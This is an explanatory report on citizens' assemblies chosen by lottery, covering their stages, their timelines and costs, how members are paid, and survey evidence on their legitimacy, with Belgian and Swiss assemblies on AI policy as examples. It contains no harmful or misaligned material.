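# Deliberative Assemblies: Speed, Cost, Reproducibility and Moderation, and What They Mean for Decisions about AI

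## What is a deliberative assembly, and how does it reach its recommendations?

A deliberative assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Most know little about the subject when they arrive. The commissioner is the body that orders the assembly and receives its recommendations, usually a government but sometimes a company, a university or a museum. The remit is the question the commissioner sets and any limits on what members may recommend.

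Political scientists call such groups "minipublics". Jacquet and van der Does (2020), in *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, define one as a forum for structured discussion among unorganised lay citizens, with some claim to represent the wider public. Their definition also includes forums whose organisers recruit members directly.

Selection by lottery, or sortition, goes back to classical Athens, which chose some officials that way. The modern practice began in the 1970s, when the sociologist Peter Dienel developed the "planning cell" in West Germany and Ned Crosby's first citizens' jury met in Minnesota in 1974 to consider health-care plans. In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology started holding "consensus conferences" to help parliament with technologically complex decisions. Grönlund and Setälä point out in *Deliberative mini-publics* that the early formats all dealt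 with technical matters such as urban planning and technology assessment, so asking a random group of citizens to consider a technical subject is an old use of the method.

### The stages of an assembly

Between February and April 2024, sixty Belgians met over three weekends in Brussels to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Belgium's federal government convened them while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), documents the process from the first letter to the final vote.

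The remit was deliberately very broad. It covered how the panel saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities came with it, and what political and private bodies in Europe should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers suggested that members discuss how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do, because the field was moving so fast that technical advice could soon be obsolete. They also left out any account of how the technology works. These choices made the panel's output more durable but less precise. It produced a "vision" in nine key messages, with few measures that a minister could adopt directly.

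The organisers then chose members by lottery. They sent 16,200 invitations, and 1,170 people (7.22%) signed up. People in worse socioeconomic circumstances volunteer less often, so the organisers sent them half of the main mailing. They drew the final sixty from the volunteers by stratification, which means adjusting a lottery so that members match the population, or some other target, on chosen traits. The traits were language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in European elections. People aged 16 to 25 got about a third of the seats, more than their share of the population, because the youngest were about to vote in a European election for the first time. The members matched the targets closely on sex but less closely on schooling, with 47% having some higher education against a target of 41%.

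It is usually hard to see how much self-selection distorts the pool, but figures are available for a second assembly on AI, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report of the university centre that organised it, the organisers sent 7,000 letters and received 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 of those respondents offered to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than the respondents as a whole to have a tertiary education (49.2% against 44.0%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (6.8% against 11.2%). The organisers then weighted each volunteer's chance of selection according to which gaps that person would fill. In the final group of 40, the share with a tertiary education fell to 37.5% and the share on the right rose to 8.1%. Such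 weighting can correct only for traits the organisers measure. If people who give up two weekends to talk about AI are also unusually curious about it, quotas for age and education will not correct for that.

Assemblies need to offer people more than an invitation to get them to attend. Members of the Belgian panel were each paid €320 on completing it. They also received meals, child care, and a hotel if they lived far away, and they could speak their own language throughout. All sixty attended at the start, and three later dropped out.

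The members then learn about the subject, usually, according to Grönlund and Setälä, by reading balanced briefing papers and questioning experts. The Belgian organisers thought an opening lecture on AI and its challenges would impose a framework, so they instead began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, collected the members' questions, and had experts answer them the next day. Whoever chooses the experts has considerable influence over what follows. In the Swiss assembly, a professor from the organising centre gave the introductory lecture and was also one of the speakers at the hearings on day two. Members rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is somewhat reassuring, but people new to a subject are not well placed to notice what a lecture leaves out.

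Most of the discussion happens in small groups, each with a facilitator, a trained moderator who enforces the rules of discussion and draws out quieter members. Facilitators range from passive chairs to active referees, and Grönlund and Setälä note that they may take an even more active role when the group has to write a joint text. On their second weekend, the Belgian members rotated through groups on themes they had chosen, including work, health, climate, and democracy and the media. For each theme, they identified what they found desirable and undesirable in AI development, questioned experts again, and reported to the full panel.

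The members spent the last weekend drafting and voting. A third set of experts criticised the draft, the members revised it, and on the Sunday afternoon they voted on each message in turn. Nearly all voted in favour every time, but they were voting on whether to put the message in the report, which is a weaker test than whether they backed every proposal inside it. Some dissenters thought the panel knew too little about economics to have a separate message on it, and one man abstained on the last message because he had felt barely able to join the debate, although he agreed with the content. Members of the Swiss assembly were more closely involved in the wording. They watched the edits on a large screen, voted where they had to on which proposals to keep, and finished with about 20. Other assemblies require a supermajority, such as 80% of the votes, for a recommendation to pass.

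In the last stage, the commissioner responds to the recommendations. In a notice published by Press Club Brussels, Hendrik Van De Velde, coordinator of the Belgian presidency, welcomed the nine messages as a help in shaping the EU's strategic agenda on AI, but this did not commit anyone to act on them. Some commissioners go further. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, the parliament must justify to a permanent citizens' body what it decides about that body's recommendations. In Gdansk, Poland, the authorities have in some cases promised to carry out recommendations that win a supermajority. Such promises are not always kept. President Macron pledged to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "unfiltered", but only a handful became policy. Jacquet and van der Does therefore distinguish between two outcomes that people often confuse: whether policymakers consider the recommendations,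 and whether the eventual decisions agree with them.

### Assemblies, juries and polls

Most of the evidence on deliberation comes from three of the formats that organisers use. Grönlund and Setälä give the typical figures below.

| Format | Members | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 | 2–5 days | Recommendations or a summary of arguments |
| Citizens' assembly | 50–160 | 20–30 days, over a series of weekends | Recommendations, normally after a vote |
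| Deliberative poll | 100 to over 1,000 | 2–3 days, often one weekend | Survey results, with no joint text |

Size affects how well a group represents the public. In a jury of 20, each person has 5% of the vote, so randomly selecting a few different people could change the majority. A deliberative poll is large enough for ordinary survey statistics. The political scientist James Fishkin invented it to estimate what the whole public would think if it could consider a question under good conditions. Members answer the same questionnaire before and after discussion, but they make no collective decision because the designers worry about group pressure. The drawback is that the commissioner gets only percentages, whereas a jury or an assembly produces a text whose wording the members have argued over.

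The labels are used loosely, so it is safer to compare processes by their size, length and output than by their names. The Belgian panel was the size of a citizens' assembly but met for only six days. The Swiss "assembly", which had 40 members and met for four days, was closer to a large jury.

Small formats are also the most common. In *Key trends*, Česnulaitytė examined 282 processes up to October 2019 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Of these, 115 were citizens' juries and similar panels, which averaged 34 members and four days. Six were full citizens' assemblies, the format that newspapers write about.

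### What counts as a good process

Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* sets out the OECD's eleven principles from 2020, which are the nearest thing to a common standard. Several apply to the commissioner, which should ask a clear, neutrally worded question about a defined public problem, publicly commit to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and report on how it implements the ones it accepts. It should also publish the design, the briefing materials and the source of funding. A team at arm's length from the commissioner should run the process and have the final say over it.

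Other principles protect the members and the quality of their discussion. Everyone should have an equal chance of selection, and the group should reflect the make-up of the public. Organisers should pay members or cover their costs, shield them from lobbying and unwanted publicity, and let them choose some of the experts and advocates they hear. Skilled facilitators should make sure every member can speak. Members should meet in person for at least four full days, with time between meetings to reflect, unless the organisers can justify fewer days. Afterwards, both members and organisers should evaluate the process.

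By this standard, the Belgian panel did well on time and on support for its members. It did less well on having a defined purpose, because its topic, "the further evolution and development of artificial intelligence", is not a clearly defined public problem.

The principles rest more on experience than on experiment. The OECD compared existing practice and earlier sets of standards, consulted 14 practitioners, officials and academics, several of whom organise assemblies for a living, and invited public comment. It did not test four-day assemblies against two-day ones, so the four-day minimum is best read as the informed judgement of people who have run many assemblies. The parent study, the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, adds that the method suits dilemmas about values, problems that involve trade-offs, and long-term issues.

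### How common assemblies are

Organisers have run over 1,000 such processes worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a 2026 paper from an organisation that campaigns for their wider use. The figure rests partly on DemocracyNext's own forthcoming data and includes processes at schools, museums, banks and pension funds as well as governments. The OECD's database has 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023, according to its *Innovative citizen participation*. In the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, which covers member countries only, the yearly number peaks at 62 in 2021, and 70% of the cases from 2021 to 2023 are local or regional. A typical assembly has therefore advised a town or region on a local matter, and national panels on a technology are a minority.

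### Legitimacy and moderation

The word "legitimacy" causes trouble in arguments about assemblies because it has two meanings. A decision has normative legitimacy if the procedure behind it gives people good reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. It has perceived legitimacy if people do accept it, which researchers can measure with surveys. An assembly may have either kind without the other. For example, people may accept the decisions of a rigged assembly that gets good publicity. Critics also dispute the normative legitimacy of assemblies in general, objecting that members are not accountable to other citizens, who never voted for them and cannot remove them.

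The term "moderate" is also ambiguous. Here, a moderate recommendation departs little from existing policy. The Swiss members' call for lasting public funding of AI research is moderate in this sense, but their proposal to tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses is much less so. Moderation differs from opinion convergence, in which members' views move closer together. A group can converge on a radical proposal, or stay divided and pass a moderate one because nothing bolder can win a majority.

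Over the three weekends, the Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The panel as a whole became more positive about AI, but these averages do not show whether members' views moved closer together.

### The problem

Almost everything that gives outsiders a reason to trust an assembly takes time or money. Organizers must send thousands of letters to run a fair lottery, and pay for fees, child care and hotel rooms to get a representative group. To become informed, members need days with experts and weeks to think. DemocracyNext, though enthusiastic about assemblies, calls them resource-intensive, slow and difficult to scale. By Česnulaitytė's figures, average costs range from about €67,000 for a jury to €1.8 million for a citizens' assembly. The Belgian panel was fairly quick, with eight weeks between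 its first and last sessions, but the presidency had already concluded negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, by the time the panel's report appeared.

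## Why does a good assembly take months, and what does it cost?

The Belgian panel's eight weeks ran only from its first session to its last. Before members can meet, someone has to settle the remit, hire an organiser, run the lottery and find witnesses. After they go home, the commissioner has to work out a reply. These stages often take longer than the sessions.

### From the commission to the reply

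DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, allows at least two months to get a firm commitment from the public authority and design the process, and another two to run the lottery. A public commissioner will probably also have to invite bids from organisations that could run the assembly.

In another chapter of the OECD's study, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė looked at how long past assemblies took. Of the 98 with data on preparation, almost all needed at least five weeks to plan their agendas and materials, and about half needed 12 weeks or more. Recruitment by invitation and lottery took three to eight weeks. The assemblies met for an average of 3.7 days, spread over 6.6 weeks.

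| Stage | Usual time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, remit and design | At least 2 months | A commissioner willing to respond |
| Invitations and lottery | 3–8 weeks | Remit and meeting dates |
| Agenda, briefing papers and witnesses | 5–12 weeks or more | Remit |
| Sessions | About 4 days over 5–7 weeks | Members, materials and witnesses |
| Final report | Varies widely | The members' final vote |
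| Commissioner's reply | Months, sometimes a year | Final report |

Organisers can run the lottery and prepare the evidence at the same time, because neither depends on the other, but both require the remit first. An invitation must tell people what they would discuss and when, and organisers cannot look for witnesses until they know the question. The sessions are also hard to shorten, since members have to hear the evidence, weigh it and write proposals before they can vote. If members may call their own witnesses, organisers need a gap between sessions to find those witnesses.

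A careful assembly takes between five and six months from commission to final vote, with two months for the remit, two for the lottery and evidence together, and six or seven weeks for meetings. If the remit were ready and preparation took only five weeks, it could finish in about 12 weeks.

A national assembly can move nearly as fast if the organiser assigns enough staff to it. President Macron announced a debate on the end of life on 13 September 2022, and the prime minister referred the question to the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body, on 9 October. The resulting citizens' convention of 185 members started in December and reported in early April 2023, less than seven months after the announcement. The convention occupied two-thirds of the council's staff throughout, according to a report for the French Senate's finance committee, *L'activité du Conseil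 économique social et environnemental consacrée à la participation citoyenne* (Bilhac, 2023).

Local assemblies are not necessarily quicker. In January 2021, Grenoble's metropolitan council voted to hold a climate convention. The convention's 150 members met over five weekends between March and October 2022, and the council received their 246 proposals in April 2023. The process took 27 months, and the sessions spanned about eight of them.

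A first assembly also needs political groundwork. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes four places that had never held one, in Luxembourg, Lithuania, The Gambia and the United States. Each needed around 18 months of work, including training, advocacy and building a network of supporters. In Deschutes County, Oregon, the lead organiser spent three months talking to elected officials before two local governments agreed in writing to receive and respond to the recommendations.

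All the organisers told MacDonald-Nelson and colleagues that their work was only half done when the assembly finished. Most recommendations involve more than one department, and they can stall if nobody knows who is responsible for them. The Deschutes members met decision-makers again after six and twelve months. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, the council is including as many recommendations as it can in its 2027 budget, so its reply has to follow the budget calendar.

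### A local budget

*Frequently asked questions*, by Involve, a British non-profit that runs assemblies, includes an indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and paying members, and their travel | £20,000–30,000 |
| Expenses of witnesses and advisory group | £500–1,500 |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–15,000 |
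| Preparation and design | £15,000–25,000 |
| Running the meetings | £20,000–30,000 |
| Reporting and contact with members | £3,000–6,000 |
| **Total** | **£66,000–107,500** |

This comes to between £1,320 and £2,150 per member. Fifty people meeting for 32 hours make 1,600 participant-hours, so each participant-hour costs £41 to £67. More than half of the money pays for designing, running and writing up the assembly. Paying the members about £75 a day for four days comes to £15,000.

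The budget doesn't include the commissioner's own staff, publicity or outside evaluation, so it is best read as a minimum for a small assembly held near its members' homes. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a much higher range of £150,000 to £750,000 for assemblies of 50 to 250 people.

A city's budget can leave out much of an assembly's cost when private money and unpaid help cover the rest. According to New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025), an account of a panel discussion among organisers and officials, Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its assembly. Private money, help from non-profits and volunteered staff time brought the full value to nearly half a million dollars.

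### Why half the members cost more than half the money

Some costs grow with the number of members and others do not. A simple formula separates them:

*total = fixed costs + members × (recruitment per head + daily cost × days)*

The middle of Involve's ranges gives a total of about £86,800. Design, reporting and witnesses cost much the same for 25 members as for 50. The venue and the meetings are mixed: an assembly needs a lead facilitator and a hall whatever its size, but the number of lunches and small-group facilitators depends on how many people come. If half of the venue and meeting costs are fixed, the fixed costs total about £43,600. Recruitment and travel then cost about £200 per head, and each member costs about £166 a day, including the £75 payment:

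*£43,600 + 50 × (£200 + £166 × 4) = £86,800*

Halving the membership to 25 cuts the total by only a quarter, to £65,200, and raises the cost per member from about £1,740 to £2,610. This assumes that half of the venue and meeting costs grow with membership. The saving would be 35% if all of them did and 14% if none did, so it is less than half in either case.

By the same formula, doubling the membership to 100 raises the total by only half, to £130,000, so extra members are fairly cheap once the commissioner has paid for the design.

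Cutting a 50-member assembly from four days of meetings to two saves 19%, according to the formula. The real saving would be closer to 30%, because organisers also pay for the hall and the lead facilitator by the day.

### From a city to a country

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known expensive assembly. In 2023 the government itemised its cost in reply to *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a written question from Sitzenstuhl, a member of the National Assembly. It gave a total of €5,974,675, although the listed items add up to about €5.87 million. In an earlier answer to the National Assembly, the government had put the budget at €5.43 million. These differences are too small to affect the comparison below, which uses a rounded €5.9 million.

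| Assembly | Members | Meetings | Total | Per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involve's indicative local assembly | About 50 | 32 hours | £66,000–107,500 | £1,320–2,150 |
| Grenoble climate convention | 150 | 5 weekends, March–October 2022 | About €0.5 million | About €3,300 |
| French end-of-life convention | 185 | 9 sessions, December 2022–April 2023 | €4.7 million | About €25,400 |
| French climate convention | 150 | October 2019–February 2021 | €5.9 million | About €39,300 |

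According to the government, the climate convention ran until February 2021, but Bilhac says it ended in June 2020. Bilhac also notes that the pandemic disrupted the convention's schedule, which added about €1 million to the cost.

The Grenoble and national climate conventions had the same number of members and the same broad subject, but the national one cost about twelve times as much. The largest difference was in facilitation, on which the national convention spent €2.1 million, over a third of its budget. Grenoble paid its contractor €212,000 and trained 30 of its own officials to help. Selecting members by lottery cost €282,000 for the national convention and about €40,000 for Grenoble. The national convention also spent €814,000 on members' meals, hotels, trains and similar costs, and €500,000 on communication.

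The end-of-life convention cut its facilitation bill by about €0.7 million, partly by using five of the council's own staff as facilitators at each session. But spending on meals, hotels and travel rose by nearly as much. The national railway had paid 75% of the price of members' train tickets for the climate convention because the subject related to its business, but the organisers could not negotiate such a discount for a convention on the end of life. They had planned to spend €3.05 million on it and spent €4.7 million.

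These figures are high even for national assemblies. According to Bilhac, Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 cost about a quarter as much as the French climate convention, although it lasted more than a year and a half and covered five subjects. No other national climate assembly in Europe cost more than €2 million. Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped organise the Irish assemblies, told the French organisers that their process was too complicated and warned them about contractors who sell complex designs to make themselves indispensable. The French figures therefore reflect one way of organising a national assembly more than the lowest price of a good one.

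North American assemblies cost more than Involve's local assembly and less than the French conventions. According to New America, an assembly that spent five weekends on a disputed land-use question in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000, and the Deschutes assembly on youth homelessness had $300,000 in private funding. An assembly on whether to merge the British Columbia municipalities of Victoria and Saanich had a budget of 750,000 Canadian dollars (about US$550,000), split equally between the two municipalities and the province.

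Totals for transnational panels are harder to find. The cost table in Česnulaitytė has no figure for World Wide Views, an international format. The nearest figure is an average of about €250,000 for "citizens' dialogues", which organisers have held both within countries and across borders. Going by the cost model, a transnational panel would spend more per member on long journeys and hotels, and would need interpreters for every extra language, even one that only a few members speak.

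### Paying the members

Payments to members are the easiest large item to remove from a budget. They make up about 17% of the middle estimate for Involve's assembly. Of the 172 processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 44% paid members, 13% covered only travel or other expenses, and 43%, most of them local, offered nothing.

Members' pay varies a good deal. Involve's *How do I setup a citizens' assembly?* calls £50 a day essential and £75 desirable. The French climate convention paid €86.04 a day, the rate for jurors in serious criminal trials, and added €10.03 an hour for members who lost earnings. Boulder, Colorado, pays each participant $1,000. These stipends, together with child care, translation and transport, are the assembly's largest costs.

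The argument for paying assembly members is that people without savings or paid leave cannot otherwise afford to come. newDemocracy Foundation's *Financial Compensation for Citizens in Mini-Publics* (2020) traces this argument to Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who held that poverty should not keep anyone out of politics.

Few people accept an invitation to an assembly. The response rate was 2.5% in Deschutes County and 5–6% in Esch and in Vilnius, Lithuania. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*, an excerpt from an essay, puts the average at 15% across all kinds of assembly and 4% for the most demanding. It argues that those who accept tend to be better off, more partisan and more confident of their abilities. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, list low acceptance as one of four basic obstacles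 to claiming that assemblies represent the public.

The benefit of payment is less clear. The OECD did not collect response rates for different groups, so Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could not draw conclusions about payment from its data. They cite other work suggesting that payment brings in young people and people on low incomes.

The best experimental evidence on paying people to take part comes from medicine. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) used a COVID-19 antibody study that offered people randomly chosen sums for taking part. According to *What Drives Gaps in Scientific Study Participation*, a summary from the research institute NORC, an offer of $100 raised participation from 6% to 17%, and $500 raised it to 29%. The $100 offer attracted more people from every group but widened the gaps between groups, and only the $500 offer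 closed them.

If assemblies work the same way, a modest payment could bring in more volunteers while making the pool less representative. But four days of discussion is a much bigger commitment than a health study, so an assembly might have to offer much more than $500 to have the same effect. Stratification would also correct some of the imbalance afterwards.

Assemblies could run this experiment themselves by offering different sums to different groups of invited people. *Low acceptance rate as an anti-democratic excuse* (2023), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, complains that even promoters of the method do not try generous pay. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down places in three Belgian assemblies, but the blog objects that his article gives payment only one sentence. In *Participation in the Good Council* (2025), a study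 of an Austrian assembly on redistribution, Haselmayer also doubts that current payments are fair or make assemblies more inclusive. He thinks public authorities would struggle to justify paying as much as that assembly did, and suggests emphasising different aspects of an assembly to different groups.

The Gambian assembly recruited in person instead. Its organisers spent three days visiting 42 villages, choosing five people at random in each and explaining the assembly's purpose to them. They then selected 30 members from this pool of 210, and only seven people declined. Rural Gambia differs too much from a European city for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a letter from a stranger may put people off as much as the lack of money does.

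Removing the stipend therefore saves about a sixth of a local assembly's budget and probably loses some poorer and younger volunteers, although nobody has measured how many. Keeping a small stipend does not guarantee that these volunteers will come.

### What other cuts would lose

Meeting for fewer days would save both time and money. Bilhac proposes limiting French conventions to five or six sessions, compared with nine for the end-of-life convention, but Involve treats 30 hours as the minimum and prefers 45 or more. Members need time to learn, discuss and decide, and an assembly that is too short leaves too little time for one of these. Some Belgian members doubted their panel's grasp of economics, which suggests that even six days can be too few, though it doesn't show how many would be enough.

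Calling fewer witnesses would save almost no money, because the expenses of witnesses and advisers make up only about 1% of the total in Involve's budget. It would mainly save the organisers' time, since they have to find and brief the speakers. But members who hear from only a few people may never hear the best objection to a proposal, and that loss could be serious. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also argue that the public is more likely to trust an assembly that hears a wide range of views and lets members ask for information. This is reasonable, but they do not test it by varying the number of witnesses.

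Meeting only online removes the cost of hotels, trains and halls, so it should save the most where members live far apart. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, sponsored an assembly on the country's role in the world that met entirely by video and cost an estimated €1.85 million. Bilhac gives a planned budget of €3 million for each of the Bundestag's later assemblies, which were to have 160 members. The difference suggests that meeting online saves a substantial amount, but the assemblies also differed in subject and design, and even the online one cost more than the Irish assembly. A local assembly would save less, since venue and catering make up only about an eighth of its cost.

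Online meetings also add costs. DemocracyNext notes that members may need equipment, an internet connection and help using the tools. Drawing on practice, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say that members need considerable time face to face to build trust and work through a complex issue together. A loss of trust is harder to measure in money than the cost of hotel rooms.

### Expensive compared with what?

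Defenders of assemblies often compare their cost with that of elections. New America, for example, compares the budgets of North American assemblies with the nearly $16 billion that the United States spent on the 2024 election cycle. This comparison is not very useful, because election spending helps to choose a whole government, while an assembly usually advises on one question.

An assembly's cost is better judged against the budget of the body that pays for it. Grenoble's convention cost about €0.5 million over three years, a minor expense for a metropolitan area with an operating budget of €600 million. The end-of-life convention took more than 10% of the CESE's 2023 budget and exceeded the €4.2 million set aside for all citizen participation that year, so the council would have to give up other work to hold another.

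Commissioners can also compare an assembly with cheaper public consultations. In 2022, the CESE spent €106,000 on a consultation about more frugal ways of living, which attracted 5,200 people online and brought 37 citizens together for a day. The end-of-life convention cost about 44 times as much. For the extra money, the CESE got members chosen by lottery instead of whoever visited a website, and nine sessions of discussion instead of one day. The value for money depends on whether these features improve the advice or give the public more reason to accept it.

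## What legitimacy do the time and money buy?

Defenders claim that a good assembly has both normative and perceived legitimacy. The normative case has four premises, each open to objection: everyone has an equal chance of selection, members reach an informed judgement, they give their reasons in public, and they are free from electoral and commercial pressure.

### An equal chance of selection

An assembly can't seat everyone, so it offers everyone the same chance of a seat. This is defended as a form of political equality, since nobody gets in by being rich or well connected. *What Would Dahl Say?*, by O'Flynn and Sood, tests this claim against the political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria. Dahl held that a democratic process should include everyone it binds, let them take part effectively, help them understand the question, count their votes equally and leave them in control of the agenda.

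O'Flynn and Sood, who look mainly at deliberative polls, find that practice often falls short on inclusion. Organisers who recruit by random telephone calls cannot reach prisoners, hospital patients or homeless people. At best, people have an equal chance of being invited, and on average about three-quarters of those invited do not attend. Attendance ranged from 4.1% in an Argentine poll to nearly 92% in a Chinese one, and those who came were typically more knowledgeable than those who did not.

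Even a perfect lottery would give each person very little influence. In a country of ten million, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a seat in an assembly of 100. Defenders of assemblies can fairly reply that a single vote hardly ever decides a national election either, but voters get that vote at every election, while most people will never sit in an assembly.

### Informed judgement

Members have time to study a question that most voters never look at closely. According to O'Flynn and Sood, participants in deliberative polls learn a fair amount on average, but among those who start out ill-informed, the better educated learn more. Participants learn about two-thirds of the public facts they pick up before the small groups meet, and some never finish the briefing papers. In discussion, the more knowledgeable members speak far more than the others. Nobody checks the facts that members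 tell one another, so groups probably pass on errors too.

More time would help with some of this. A group of 20 with five hours to talk has at most 15 minutes per person, often split across several issues. A longer assembly can give each person more time to speak, which is a large part of the benefit of the extra days.

### Reasons given in public

An assembly usually publishes a report with its arguments, which outsiders can check, whereas voters never have to explain a secret ballot. But few outsiders look. Ireland has held several national assemblies, on subjects as prominent as abortion and same-sex marriage, yet a survey cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) found that about a third of Irish voters had never heard of the 2016–18 Citizens' Assembly. Halfway through Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, about 70% of the people surveyed in *Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet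 and colleagues, 2024) had heard of it, but on average they could answer only one of three factual questions about it.

### Freedom from pressure

Members of an assembly don't need votes or donations, so they can recommend a tax that would make a politician lose the next election. But this independence also makes them less accountable. Nobody elected them, and they don't risk losing a seat, as a legislator does, if they neglect the public.

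This objection is serious for an assembly that makes binding decisions but much weaker for one that only advises, because ministers still decide and voters can remove them. The drawback is that electoral pressure returns when ministers choose which recommendations to accept.

### Lafont's objection to deference

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving assemblies the power to decide would lower the legitimacy of the political system as a whole. Her objection applies even to a perfectly run assembly.

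Lafont, like most defenders of assemblies, holds that people who must obey a law should be able to accept it for reasons that others have given them. Members of an assembly hear evidence and some change their minds, while everyone else keeps the views they held before. If the assembly decides, the rest of the public must obey a conclusion they did not reach, for reasons they may never have heard. Lafont calls this "blind deference". On this argument, informing the members well makes the problem worse, because their views move further from those of the people they are supposed to represent.

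One remedy is to let the public vote on the recommendations, but Lafont (2017) argues that voters who don't know the assembly's reasons will vote on their original, uninformed opinions, and the benefit of the assembly will be lost.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) also rejects the idea that assembly members can speak for others because they are ordinary people. She compares it to the populist idea of a leader who embodies the people. A member may share a voter's age, schooling and home town and still disagree with that voter about the question being decided.

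One reply, Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), proposes pairing a legislative chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. The public could then examine any bill when it reached the elected chamber, if not before. This would reduce the blindness and restore some control by giving elected politicians a check on the assembly, which would put it close to the position of an advisory assembly today.

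People routinely defer to judges they did not choose and laws they have never read, and they could do little else if they insisted on examining the reasons for every rule. But they should have good grounds for their trust. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) describes proposals to treat assemblies as "trusted proxies", sources of information that citizens and politicians can rely on. Someone who knows that an assembly was chosen by a fair lottery, heard both sides and explained its conclusions has some reason to take its advice seriously.

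This is a good answer to the charge of blindness, but it does not remedy the lack of control. It is therefore a stronger argument for assemblies that advise than for assemblies that rule. It also assumes that people notice whether an assembly was well run, which researchers can test.

Lafont would keep assemblies but have them address the public. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of her book by the same name, she wants them to help citizens filter information and recognise misleading arguments. There is some evidence that this works. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of citizens writes a statement to help voters judge a ballot measure. Himmelroos and colleagues cite studies in which people who read these statements learned facts and became better at seeing other points of view. These effects depended little on whether readers considered the panel legitimate.

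### When the government ignores the recommendation

In the winter of 2020–21, Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, replacing most other benefits and funded by higher taxes. Each person then read a fictional account of how Ireland had decided. A third read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had agreed with them, and a third that an assembly had disagreed with them. In every account, either parliament or a referendum made the final decision, which went against the reader. The researchers studied only people on the losing side because winners tend to accept a decision however it is made. They had registered their design and analysis in advance.

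Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. When parliament decided without an assembly, fairness averaged about 4.8 and acceptance about 5.6. The table shows the changes from these averages.

| Change to the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an assembly, with a final decision that follows its recommendation | +0.96 | +0.58 |
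| Adding an assembly, with a final decision that goes against its recommendation | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Overruling the assembly removed about half of the gain in perceived fairness and left no reliable gain in acceptance. Whether parliament or the voters overruled it made no significant difference. Respondents still thought no worse of the process than if there had been no assembly. The gains came from people with little trust in politicians. Those with more trust gave similar ratings with or without an assembly.

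The government's disregard for the assembly may explain only part of the loss of legitimacy. The final decision went against every respondent, so any assembly the government ignored had sided with the respondent. Some people may have been annoyed to lose after a group of well-informed citizens had agreed with them. Inattention is another concern, because 40% of respondents could not correctly recall the final decision afterwards, although the results were similar among those who remembered the whole story.

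The evidence extends beyond Ireland and basic income. Germann and colleagues cite a Belgian experiment on transport policy, by van Dijk and Lefevere, that produced a similar pattern. Ignoring both recommendations reduced the legitimacy benefit more than ignoring one.

Governments often ignore assemblies' recommendations. By a count that Germann and colleagues cite, the French government rejected 53% of the climate convention's proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. Neither experiment tested how people react when a government partly implements recommendations or ignores one assembly after another. Repeated disappointment could plausibly do more harm than a single case in a survey.

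### Does the public care who the members are?

Paulis and colleagues ran an experiment using real facts about the 60 members of Luxembourg's climate assembly. In May and June 2022, while the assembly was still at work, they surveyed 2,250 residents, who all read a short description of it. A control group read nothing more, while six other groups each learned one fact about how the members compared with the population. For example, 40% of members had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. Of the six characteristics, only the share of Luxembourg nationals was the same in the assembly and the population, at 53%.

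Respondents then rated how likely they were to accept such an assembly's recommendations. The control group averaged 6.2 out of 10, and none of the six facts changed the average significantly.

The results differed with people's earlier opinions of assemblies. People who had been sceptical or undecided averaged 6.4 if they learned about the match on nationality, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Enthusiasts became less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little schooling, too many government supporters or too many people with strong pro-climate views. People seem to react when a fact contradicts what they already believed.

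These subgroup results warrant some caution. Six facts and two groups make 12 comparisons, so chance alone would produce 0.6 significant results on average at the usual 5% threshold. Paulis and colleagues found four, which suggests a real pattern, but any one of them could be due to chance. The result for sceptics also depends on a single fact about nationality, which is a sensitive issue in a country where nearly half the residents are foreign nationals.

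### Does the public notice good design?

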